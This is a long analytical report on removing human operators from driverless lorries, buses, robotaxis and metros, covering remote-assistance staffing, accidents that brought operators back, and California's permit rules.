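The regulator received more than 400 comments on Aurora's second application. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their lorries, argued that a simple warning triangle is valuable because it still works when complicated equipment fails. CDLLife quotes a comment saying that even a very bright beacon doesn't extend the warning back up the road. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, called the exemption "regulatory malpractice".

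The companies replied that wind can blow triangles over, that drivers sometimes misplace them, and that beacons can have two power supplies. Supporters also stressed the danger to drivers who get out to place triangles. That danger is a good reason to give staffed lorries beacons too, as Aurora suggested, but it does not show that an unattended lorry with beacons is as safe for passing traffic as a staffed one with triangles.

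Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, took the dispute to court, arguing that the earlier waivers exposed him to a greater risk of hitting a stopped lorry. The regulator answered that he might never encounter one. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. The same day, Giannoulias asked it to reconsider, saying that an Aurora employee had supplied internal material about the company's operations and staff safety.

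Unions have also sought laws that would keep a person in the cab no matter how good the technology becomes. Hayek reports that the Teamsters, one of America's largest unions, backed a Nevada bill requiring a trained human safety operator in every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. The bill passed the state senate but failed in the assembly. California's legislature passed similar bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

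The Teamsters say driverless lorries are dangerous and would replace their members. More testing and stricter reporting could address the safety concern, but safer lorries would be more likely to replace drivers. Supporters say automation would relieve a driver shortage and keep lorries moving while a human driver would be resting. If so, the first unattended lorries may take jobs that companies struggle to fill, but a fleet of tens of thousands would compete directly with working drivers.

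Mining companies have found it easier to reach a settlement with their staff. The OECD reports that converting trucks to autonomous operation at two of Rio Tinto's mines eliminated about 200 jobs, and that the company expected to cut 500 jobs, or about 4% of its workforce in the region, across all 16 mines. Rio Tinto promised new roles and retraining, and helped the state government set up courses in robotics and data analysis. It owned the trucks, ran the mines and had other jobs to offer, whereas a self-employed driver who loses work to Aurora has no such employer.

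### Norway's buses

A city bus follows a fixed route, which its operator can survey in advance and choose for its simplicity. It also carries passengers, some standing, so braking hard whenever the software's confidence is low can injure people.

Zurich airport began running autonomous shuttle buses for staff in March 2025, with safety drivers on board, on a route that avoids the taxiways. cash.ch's *Flughafen Zürich lässt Shuttlebusse ohne Sicherheitsperson fahren* reports that the airport removed the drivers about 18 months later, after the two buses had covered more than 15,000 km. The buses were to carry no passengers for their first four weeks without drivers, and the former safety drivers now watch them remotely.

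An eight-seat minibus on Turin's streets needed its safety operator much more. *Italia testează transportul public al viitorului* (Moise, 2026) reports 640 takeovers in 1,280 km, or one every 2 km, and 471 sudden stops, but no accidents. Some takeovers were probably precautionary, but a service that needs so many is far from ready to run without an operator. In Gothenburg, a tram ran into the back of a self-driving bus about an hour after the bus entered service in May 2026. The transport authority ended that part of the trial because it judged city-centre traffic too complex for the technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*.

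Norway has taken longer but made more progress with self-driving buses. Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega* reports that in 2016, politicians in Stavanger wanted self-driving buses on the streets as soon as possible. The first one entered regular service in 2018, in a closed area outside the city. Buses with safety drivers began running in ordinary traffic in 2022.

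In April 2026 the national road authority allowed the companies to remove the safety driver, and a bus carried passengers in normal traffic with nobody at the wheel. The route links a suburb with a hospital and a university. The authority's director said tests had shown that the bus responded to pedestrians at crossings and behaved at least as well as a good driver. The transport minister pointed out that Stavanger has roads reserved for buses, which makes automated driving easier.

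The April runs were a pilot, and Futurism reported that public service would follow in May if they went well. On 21 May, Infostart's *Norvégiában már sofőrre sincs szükség ehhez a buszhoz* (2026) still described the service as coming soon. On 22 July, Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reported that the bus was going into service without a safety driver and called it the first in Europe. However, Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reports that buses in Tampere, Finland, stopped carrying safety drivers on 24 June.

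The Stavanger bus therefore had a safety driver for about four years from 2022. But according to Tu.no, a host still rides on the bus, and a control centre has to approve lane changes and overtaking. By the definition used for trains and robotaxis, the bus is still in attended operation, so its supervised period has not ended.

The host also affects whether the bus saves money. Rzeczpospolita's *Norwegia wprowadza autonomiczny autobus bez kierowcy do ruchu miejskiego* quotes the company behind the control system as saying one remote worker can look after several buses, which would help towns that cannot find enough drivers. A host on every bus cancels much of that benefit, as an attendant on every train would in London.

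## The staff who remain in control rooms

If the Stavanger bus stops carrying a host, people in a control centre will still have to approve its lane changes. Robotaxis, unattended metros and Rio Tinto's ore trains also have remote staff who step in when something goes wrong. Companies publish little about how much these people do.

Much of the published information about remote staff for road vehicles dates from early 2026. In February, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven American self-driving companies about their remote staff. His office released all seven replies, including Aurora's (2026), along with its own report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

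### How a vehicle gets help

In remote assistance, the vehicle asks for advice and keeps driving itself. Waymo's letter to Markey describes roughly these steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even if it could confidently carry on.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path. Some requests are as simple as checking whether anyone is in the car.
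4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

Staff take seconds on average to answer a car's question, and Waymo says its cars resolve most of their questions before the answer arrives. In one of the company's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up and the agent proposes rejoining traffic.

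Motional, another robotaxi company, says its cars are usually stopped or barely moving when they get help. The car sends the agent a proposed plan to approve or change. For example, the agent might suggest two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. If that fails, the company can send someone to the car.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a video link, so any delay in the link makes the vehicle harder to control. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour covers nearly 9 metres in that time, compared with 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour.

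Tesla is the only one of the seven companies to say that its staff may drive cars remotely. They can take over only when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets its American emergency team move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training.

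| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Only with the 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, 500 at worst |
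| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |

Most of these staff respond to requests, so the experiments on people watching several displays only partly apply to them. They still get tired, and companies manage this in different ways. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks.

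A metro controller has less to interpret and more direct control than a robotaxi agent. If a train fails between stations and a remote reset doesn't work, the controller can send another train to couple to it and move it, or send someone to the train. UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) notes that a driver can often keep a train with a minor fault in service, whereas an unattended line has to withdraw it. Unattended lines therefore need better maintenance as well as a control room.

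Passengers can also talk to the control room. Human Transit's *Frequency and Freedom on Driverless Rapid Transit* points out that Vancouver's trains have the same emergency intercom as a staffed metro, but a controller answers instead of a driver. The controller can probably see more of the emergency and call on more help than a driver could. Staff also travel around the network checking fares and helping passengers, but not every train has a staff member aboard.

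### Forty-three cars for each Waymo agent

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, when the company had 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 include the emergency team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing.

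The ratio overstates how many cars each agent supported at once, because many of the 3,000 were parked, charging or being cleaned. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour on the road, about 1,200 were moving at any moment, or 17 per agent.

It also understates how many people the company needs. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. That is about one agent on the payroll for every ten cars. The fleet also needs mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, and Waymo says remote agents are a small part of the workforce supporting it.

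These figures do set a limit on how much help the cars receive. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for every hour an agent was on duty. Even if agents worked without a pause, they could spend an average of only 1 minute 46 seconds on each ride, which is too little to drive the cars remotely for most of the journey. Human Progress (2026) similarly argues that with so few agents, the cars must handle most situations alone.

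But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. If each request took an agent 15 seconds, the same staff could answer up to seven requests per ride. Or they might answer only one every ten rides and spend most of their shift waiting. A company with many spare agents would look more dependent on humans than one with so few that its cars had to wait for an answer.

None of the seven companies gave Markey a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, and Waymo's can be calculated only because it published its fleet size. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty with its whole fleet running. But the Chinese figure was a regulatory minimum, so it does not show that Chinese cars needed 14 times as much help as Waymo's.

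### How many staff an unattended metro saves

Metros have been removing drivers for much longer. In *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015) collected data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews with members of two international metro benchmarking groups. They concluded that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Wage bills might fall by less, since some metros pay staff more on unattended lines.

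Seven metros reported that unattended lines cost more to build. Two had estimated the return on that investment at 10% to 15% a year. Those two may not be typical, and Transport for London's estimate for converting the Underground was far less favourable.

Staff savings vary widely, probably depending largely on whether stations keep their staff. Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* summarizes related work at Imperial College London, in which researchers divided the number of operational staff by the number of trains and stations in service to compare lines of different lengths. Some of the staffing levels were planned rather than recorded.

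This measure can exaggerate the savings on a line that runs shorter trains more often, which UITP presents as one of the benefits of automation. Suppose a line has 165 staff, 25 stations and 30 trains, or three staff for each train or station. If it runs 60 trains of half the length instead, the figure falls by 35% to 1.9, although nobody has left and the line carries no more passengers. Counting staff per car-kilometre would avoid the problem, since the same number of cars would travel the same distance.

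UITP reports that automated lines cost 25% to 35% less to run per car-kilometre. It attributes the saving to lower energy use, better use of trains and fewer empty journeys, so the figure does not measure staff reductions. The figures come from metros that chose automation and belong to an association that promotes it. An independent comparison of the same lines before and after conversion would be stronger evidence.

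Staffing can fall so far because an unattended line no longer needs one employee for each train. UITP describes planning shifts around response times instead. Suppose a hypothetical line has 25 stations two minutes apart, trains run every two minutes, and someone must be able to reach any station within ten minutes. After waiting up to two minutes for a train, each person could reach four stations in either direction in time, so three people could cover the line. A round trip takes at least 96 minutes, so the line needs at least 48 trains and, if each had a driver, at least 48 drivers at a time. A real line would need more than three people to respond to incidents, because one incident could occupy all of them and they have other work to do.

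Roving staff may help passengers, restart escalators or reset platform doors. The Danish Ministry of Transport has also proposed replacing drivers on Copenhagen's suburban railway with staff who move between trains and stations. A metro that moves all its drivers into such jobs may improve its service without reducing its wage bill. The Imperial researchers call a line "Attended GoA4" if its trains can run unattended but it keeps a person on every one, often for customer service.

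Reorganising staff can also save labour without removing drivers. Barcelona's metro company introduced jobs combining station and train work in 2004, five years before it opened its first unattended line. The Railway and Transport Strategy Centre's *The Operator's Story* (2017), based largely on interviews with the company's managers, credits these jobs with better productivity across the network. It also reports "high levels of labour efficiency" on the unattended Line 9. Comparing Line 9 with a traditionally staffed line elsewhere would therefore mix the effects of automation with those of more flexible jobs.

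The people who remain can still cause accidents. Community of Metros' *COMET Preventing Human Failures in Train Operations and the OCC* reports that human failures caused most collisions and derailments across the group's member metros, and that miscommunication and multitasking were the main influences. About half of the metros used a checklist or declaration to confirm that drivers were fit for work. According to the paper, automation is making such checks just as important for control room staff.

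### The dispute over remote agents

Markey's office argues that frequent remote help would undermine companies' claims that their cars are autonomous. It also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, where none of the other six companies has any. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reports that Markey's original letter warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, shares the concern about remote staff. In March Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Unions, including the Teamsters in Nevada, have pushed for a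 person in the vehicle, a demand that remote agents would not meet.

Distance is a weak objection to remote assistance. Signals to or from the Philippines take about 100 milliseconds longer than those within the United States, and a car at 25 miles per hour travels 1.1 metres in that time. The agent then needs seconds to study the scene and reply. In five seconds the car would travel 56 metres, so it has to check the advice against its current surroundings wherever the agent is. The slowest connections matter more than typical ones, but Waymo gave Markey only median delays.

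Waymo's overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence, and the company trains them in American road rules. Markey's office says this is no substitute for an American licence. Local knowledge could matter when agents answer a car's queries about traffic law. American investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Markey's office does not know whether that agent held an American licence, so the case is not evidence that overseas staff perform worse.

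The school bus case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can check whether a suggested path would hit something. But if it requests help because it cannot determine whether it must stop for a bus, it may have no independent way to detect a wrong answer.

If Waymo's system works as the company describes, someone who seized an overseas centre could not steer its cars, because the car keeps control of the driving and only the American team can use the 2 mph tool. An intruder might still send many wrong answers at once. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. TÜV SÜD also examined cybersecurity, but its audit does not show how many wrong answers the cars would catch.

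The companies have withheld figures that could settle much of this argument. All seven refused to say how often agents intervene. Waymo fairly objects that the raw number of requests is misleading because its cars resolve most of them alone. But Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo called that confidential too. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Its cars have probably improved at avoiding obstacles, but these shares don't show whether they need less help overall.

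The rate matters because even rare mistakes add up across a large fleet. Suppose cars driving 4 million miles a week act on an agent's answer once every 50 miles, and 1% of the answers they receive are wrong. If the cars reject 95% of the wrong answers, they still follow about 40 a week. If they acted on an answer only once every 5,000 miles, they would follow fewer than one wrong answer a week.

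Response times matter most when the slowest reply could leave a vehicle somewhere dangerous. Aurora says its lorries must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, so a shortage of available agents can limit how many vehicles it runs.

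Markey's office treats these automatic stops as proof that the vehicles rely on people. They do need people to finish some journeys, but a vehicle that always stops safely does not need them to prevent a crash. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the vehicle is and how many others stop at the same time, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Regulators could test whether vehicles stop safely by cutting the connection without warning during trials and recording where each vehicle stops and how long it blocks the road.

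## Accidents that brought operators back or ended a service

A company that has removed its operators may have to put them back after an accident. It can do this quickly only if it still has vehicles with controls and people trained to use them. In some of the cases below, staff returned for three months. In others they stayed for years, or the service closed before it could run without them again. Waymo's robotaxis, by contrast, have kept running without drivers through several investigations.

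### Two Japanese trains that hit the buffers

On 5 October 1993, an automatic train on Osaka's New Tram, a small rubber-tyred line, overran its stopping point at a terminus and hit the buffer. Japan's transport ministry says 215 people were injured. The ministry's list of serious accidents gives no cause, but The Japan Times (2019) reports that the train malfunctioned.

According to Japan Trains Live's *Nankō Port Town Line*, an online history that cites no sources, the line opened in 1981 with staff aboard and began running unattended in October 1991. It closed for six weeks after the accident, then reopened with staff on the trains until unattended running resumed in February 2000. If these dates are right, the trains ran unattended for two years before the accident and carried staff for more than six years after reopening.

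The Yokohama Seaside Line removed its staff again much faster. On 1 June 2019, an unattended train with 25 passengers left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously, according to a briefing for the transport ministry. The company said it was the line's first accident since it opened in 1989.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to one wire, which carried the direction signal to the motors. It had rubbed against a steel part of the train until it broke. Without a signal, the motors kept the direction of the previous trip. The station equipment was supposed to confirm the direction before departure, but it read a different wire, which indicated that the train had switched direction correctly. Nothing on the train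 could detect that it was moving backwards.

The motor controller's memory was a normal feature on trains with drivers, who would notice a wrong departure. The board found that the designers had not studied closely enough how an unattended train differs from one with a driver. It was also unclear which company was responsible for making all the parts work together.

grape Japan quotes a railway journalist, Kiyoshi Umehara, who said a driver would have realised immediately and stopped the train. The distances support this. The train travelled about 25.5 metres before the impact, which would take about seven seconds at a steady acceleration. With brakes that slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, a driver could have taken five seconds to react and still stopped short of the buffer. Three people were monitoring the line from the control room, and SoraNews24's *Driverless train reverses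 by accident in Japan, injuring over a dozen passengers* (2019) reports that none of them noticed the train reversing in time.

The service resumed three days after the accident, with drivers running about 60% of the usual number of trains. The transport ministry records that automatic running resumed on 31 August with safety staff aboard. On 6 September, 97 days after the accident, the trains went back to running unattended, with staff watching the platforms at the terminuses.

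Before then, the company had changed the wiring so that the station equipment read the same signal as the motors. It also changed the software so that the motors would not run without a direction signal, and the emergency brake would apply if the train moved without one. It removed a relay that had let trains back up after overshooting a platform, because a fault in it could have sent a train the wrong way. A railway research institute judged the changes effective, and other companies were already using similar measures.

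The ministry also checked Japan's other driverless lines and found that their trains would not have moved with the same wire broken. Those lines kept running unattended throughout, with extra monitoring of departures for about six weeks. Yokohama's trains returned to unattended running 17 months before the safety board published its final report, so the ministry and the company acted on a diagnosis of the fault without waiting for the full investigation.

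### Fifteen years of driving by hand in Washington

Washington's metro has always had operators in its cabs, but it switched from automatic to manual driving after an accident in 2009. On 22 June that year, a train running automatically hit a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 to hospital.

The signalling system detected trains by sending a signal through each section of track. A train's wheels interrupted the signal, so a missing signal meant the section was occupied. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), faulty equipment produced a false signal that looked like the real one, so the system failed to detect a stationary train. The train behind it received a command to stop, but 39 seconds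 later its permitted speed went back up to 55 mph. It hit the stationary train about 48 seconds after that. Investigators found the operator's emergency brake button pressed down.

The railway's fail-safe design protected against a lost signal but not a false one. Driving by hand did not remove that danger, because automatic train protection sends the same speed commands to hand-driven trains. The operator of the stationary train was already driving by hand when it stopped. A person driving the other train might have approached more slowly, knowing a train was close ahead, but would still have seen a permitted speed of 55 mph.

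In 2005 the same kind of fault had nearly caused two collisions near another metro station, and engineers had devised a better test for it. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test. If crews had used it after recent work near Fort Totten, they would have found the fault. The NTSB therefore blamed the metro's management and weak safety culture as well as the equipment.

CityLab's *Why U.S. Transit Systems Are Still So Far Away* reports that automatic driving was still off three years after the crash and blames underinvestment and poor management more generally. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the other lines in 2025. The NTSB explained the crash within 13 months, so most of the fifteen-year wait came after the cause was known. The metro had to repair its equipment and improve its maintenance, but it could carry passengers in the meantime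 because every train still had an operator.

### The Uber crash and the "moral crumple zone"

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one safety driver aboard. The NTSB's 2019 report found failings in the software, the driver and the company.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross its path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was likely. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately from 43 mph, slowing by 7 metres per second every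 second, it would have hit her at about 15 mph.

The safety driver was looking down towards a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, seldom checked recordings of its drivers, and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

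Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company also stopped testing on public roads elsewhere. It resumed in Pittsburgh that December with two employees in each car, and sold the programme to Aurora two years later. Uber's cars never reached routine unattended service, so the accident prolonged their supervised testing.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, who had limited control over the system. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

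Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had designed her job to rely on continuous attention, which people find hard to sustain while watching automation, and had then removed the colleague who might have helped.

The safety investigation fits Elish's argument less well. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. The driver had more control than Elish suggests, since looking at the road might have saved Herzberg's life. In Washington, the NTSB blamed the equipment and the organisations responsible for it, even though an operator was in the cab.

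Removing the operator may simply move the "moral crumple zone", the role of taking the blame when an automated system fails, to someone else. If a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, the blame may fall on that agent as the nearest human.

### How Cruise lost its permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, which might be sensible after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

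Engineers hired to investigate found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to recognise that someone was underneath it. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have checked where she was before moving again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless testing and deployment, said that Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to let the video "speak for itself" despite connection problems, and had not told the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company had intended to deceive them.

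The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. It began driving in other cities with safety drivers in 2024, but never resumed driverless service.

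General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The accident may have made the time and expense harder to accept, but it was not the only reason. A richer or more patient owner might have kept the cars running with safety drivers until regulators were satisfied.

### Waymo's cars keep running

Waymo has had several failures that led to investigations but not to the return of its drivers. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company refused. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars that December, but more violations followed. In January 2026, the NTSB opened an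 investigation.

No injuries were reported in these cases, but a child stepping off a bus may rely on traffic to stop. The violations continued after Waymo updated its software, so the update had not fully fixed the problem. If trains had kept passing red signals after such a repair, a railway regulator would probably have demanded staff aboard or stopped the service.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact, which would remove nearly 90% of its energy. Using its own model and assuming the same approach speed, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and a central question was whether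 the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the cars had to wait for answers, and some blocked the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross such junctions with less delay.

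That change did not end the blockages. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026), from the local news site Mission Local, describes Waymo cars stalling, running out of battery and needing tow trucks, most notably on 4 July 2026. Some of these stoppages had causes other than dark traffic lights, so the change could not have prevented them all. Congressman Kevin Mullin responded by proposing federal standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.

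### Why some services recovered

| Case | Harm | What happened to staffing | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 1993 | 215 injured | Crew returned to unattended trains | About 6 years |
| Yokohama, 2019 | 17 injured | Drivers, then safety staff, returned | 3 months |
| Washington, 2009 | 9 killed | Operators drove by hand | 15 years |
| Uber, 2018 | 1 killed | A second employee joined the safety driver | Until Uber sold the programme |
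| Cruise, 2023 | 1 seriously injured | Safety drivers returned in some cities | Until the robotaxi service ended |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | 1 child with minor injuries | Cars stayed driverless | Short pause after the power cut |

Severity explains part of the pattern. The deadliest accident led to the longest reversal, and Waymo's failures caused little injury. But Yokohama's train was running unattended again within 100 days of injuring 17 people, while Cruise never resumed driverless service after its car injured one person. Even an accident that hurts nobody can bring back manual driving. Japan Today's *Self-driving bus at Osaka expo has minor collision with wall* reports that an empty bus moved off after its driver had stopped it. Osaka Metro temporarily replaced five self-driving buses with manually driven ones.

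A lack of candour best explains why Cruise lost its permits, since misrepresentation was one of the stated grounds. Cruise identified the faulty response and changed the software within weeks, but by then its lack of candour had given the department reason to doubt its explanation of the accident. Candour explains much less about the railways. Problems with equipment and management were the main cause of Washington's long wait, and nothing suggests that Osaka's metro misled anyone.

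The best explanation for Yokohama's quick return is that engineers could trace the fault to a broken wire, change the circuits and show that other lines already had similar protection. Washington's engineers also found the faulty equipment, but the failure to maintain it was much harder to correct. Waymo is the clearest exception, because it kept operating even though its cars continued to pass school buses after the recall.

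Waymo's record may account for that exception. By February 2026 its cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cruise had driven about five million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash by Waymo's benchmark, so the October accident alone did not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous. But its driverless cars already had a high rate of minor crashes, and in August 2023 California had asked the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Yokohama already had thirty years of service, while Osaka had run unattended for only two. Washington's 33-year history did not help in the same way, because it included near-collisions that should have led to better maintenance.

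A service probably survives an accident when the fault can be fixed and the regulator trusts the people fixing it. A long record and honest reporting help earn that trust. Having the money to keep going and a way to carry passengers in the meantime also matters. Zoox could not bring back drivers as Yokohama did, because its robotaxis have no driver controls.

A handful of cases is too few to separate these explanations reliably. Waymo had both the mildest accidents and by far the longest driverless record of the three robotaxi companies, so either could explain why it kept running. Japanese railway officials and Californian road regulators also have different powers and different ideas of acceptable risk. These accidents are well known partly because of what followed them, so the sample probably leaves out many that caused only a brief pause. A fairer test would start with every serious incident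 reported to regulators and record whether staff returned and for how long. Waymo's cases would still not show whether its driverless record would keep the service running after its software caused a death.

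## What the law requires before the operator may leave

Many regulators set conditions that a company must meet before it runs vehicles without an operator. The strictest rules require a person aboard or beside the machine however well it works, as California does for tractors and the United States does for most freight trains. Other rules let the operator leave if the machine can contact a person elsewhere. The most permissive rules require no human on duty, and instead rely on the machine to stop safely and hold a company liable for any harm. Most recent laws for road vehicles require that the vehicle can contact a person and stop safely, and that a company is liable for harm.

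### California's three permits

California makes companies remove the operator in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026. A company first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each stage needs a separate permit and a minimum distance on public roads:

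| Before the company can | Cars | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 more miles, driverless | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Extend driverless testing to new conditions | 25,000 miles with a driver | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Low-speed vehicles have a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour. A lorry company can drive up to four fifths of each required distance in other states. It needs a million miles in total before deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

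California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the conditions for the two testing permits. Before using public roads, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble those roads and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately, and have a clean recent driving record. The sections on safety drivers require training, but they don't require a second employee or a camera to detect inattention, either of which might have helped in the Uber crash.

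For driverless testing, the company must certify that its vehicles meet SAE Level 4 or 5. The vehicles need a communication link to remote staff, with a backup network, and the company must explain what happens if the link fails. Police and firefighters must be able to reach someone within 30 seconds who understands the vehicle's situation. If emergency officials tell the company to clear an area, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The company cannot charge passengers during testing.

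The deployment permit adds conditions that address the driver's absence more directly. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how a vehicle will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, away from moving traffic where practicable. The vehicle must also keep its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

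California regulates remote staff according to how much control they have. Remote drivers need a permit and as clean a driving record as safety drivers, while remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence. California first proposed permits for both, but dropped the requirement for assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The section on assistants doesn't specify where their licences must be issued, so it does not clearly rule out Waymo's agents in the Philippines. It also sets no maximum number of vehicles per agent. California instead asks each company how it decides how many agents to have on duty.

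### What the mileage proves

These distances are far too short to prove that the operator is unnecessary. By the 3/r rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. Cars that crashed ten times as often as the average American vehicle would have a 19% chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash.

A company can drive the required distances quickly. Twenty cars covering 150 miles a day each would finish each 50,000-mile stage in 17 days. Aurora's 34 lorries drove more than 500,000 miles in three months under their temporary waiver. The mileage requirement gives regulators a record of faults and sudden braking to examine, and stops a company from going straight from a test track to operating with an empty driver's seat.

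A company must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The safety case covers 14 subjects, including the operating domain, maintenance, cybersecurity and remote staff, and the department can ask outside experts to review it. By contrast, the federal government has only encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, which Covington says have tended to be general descriptions.

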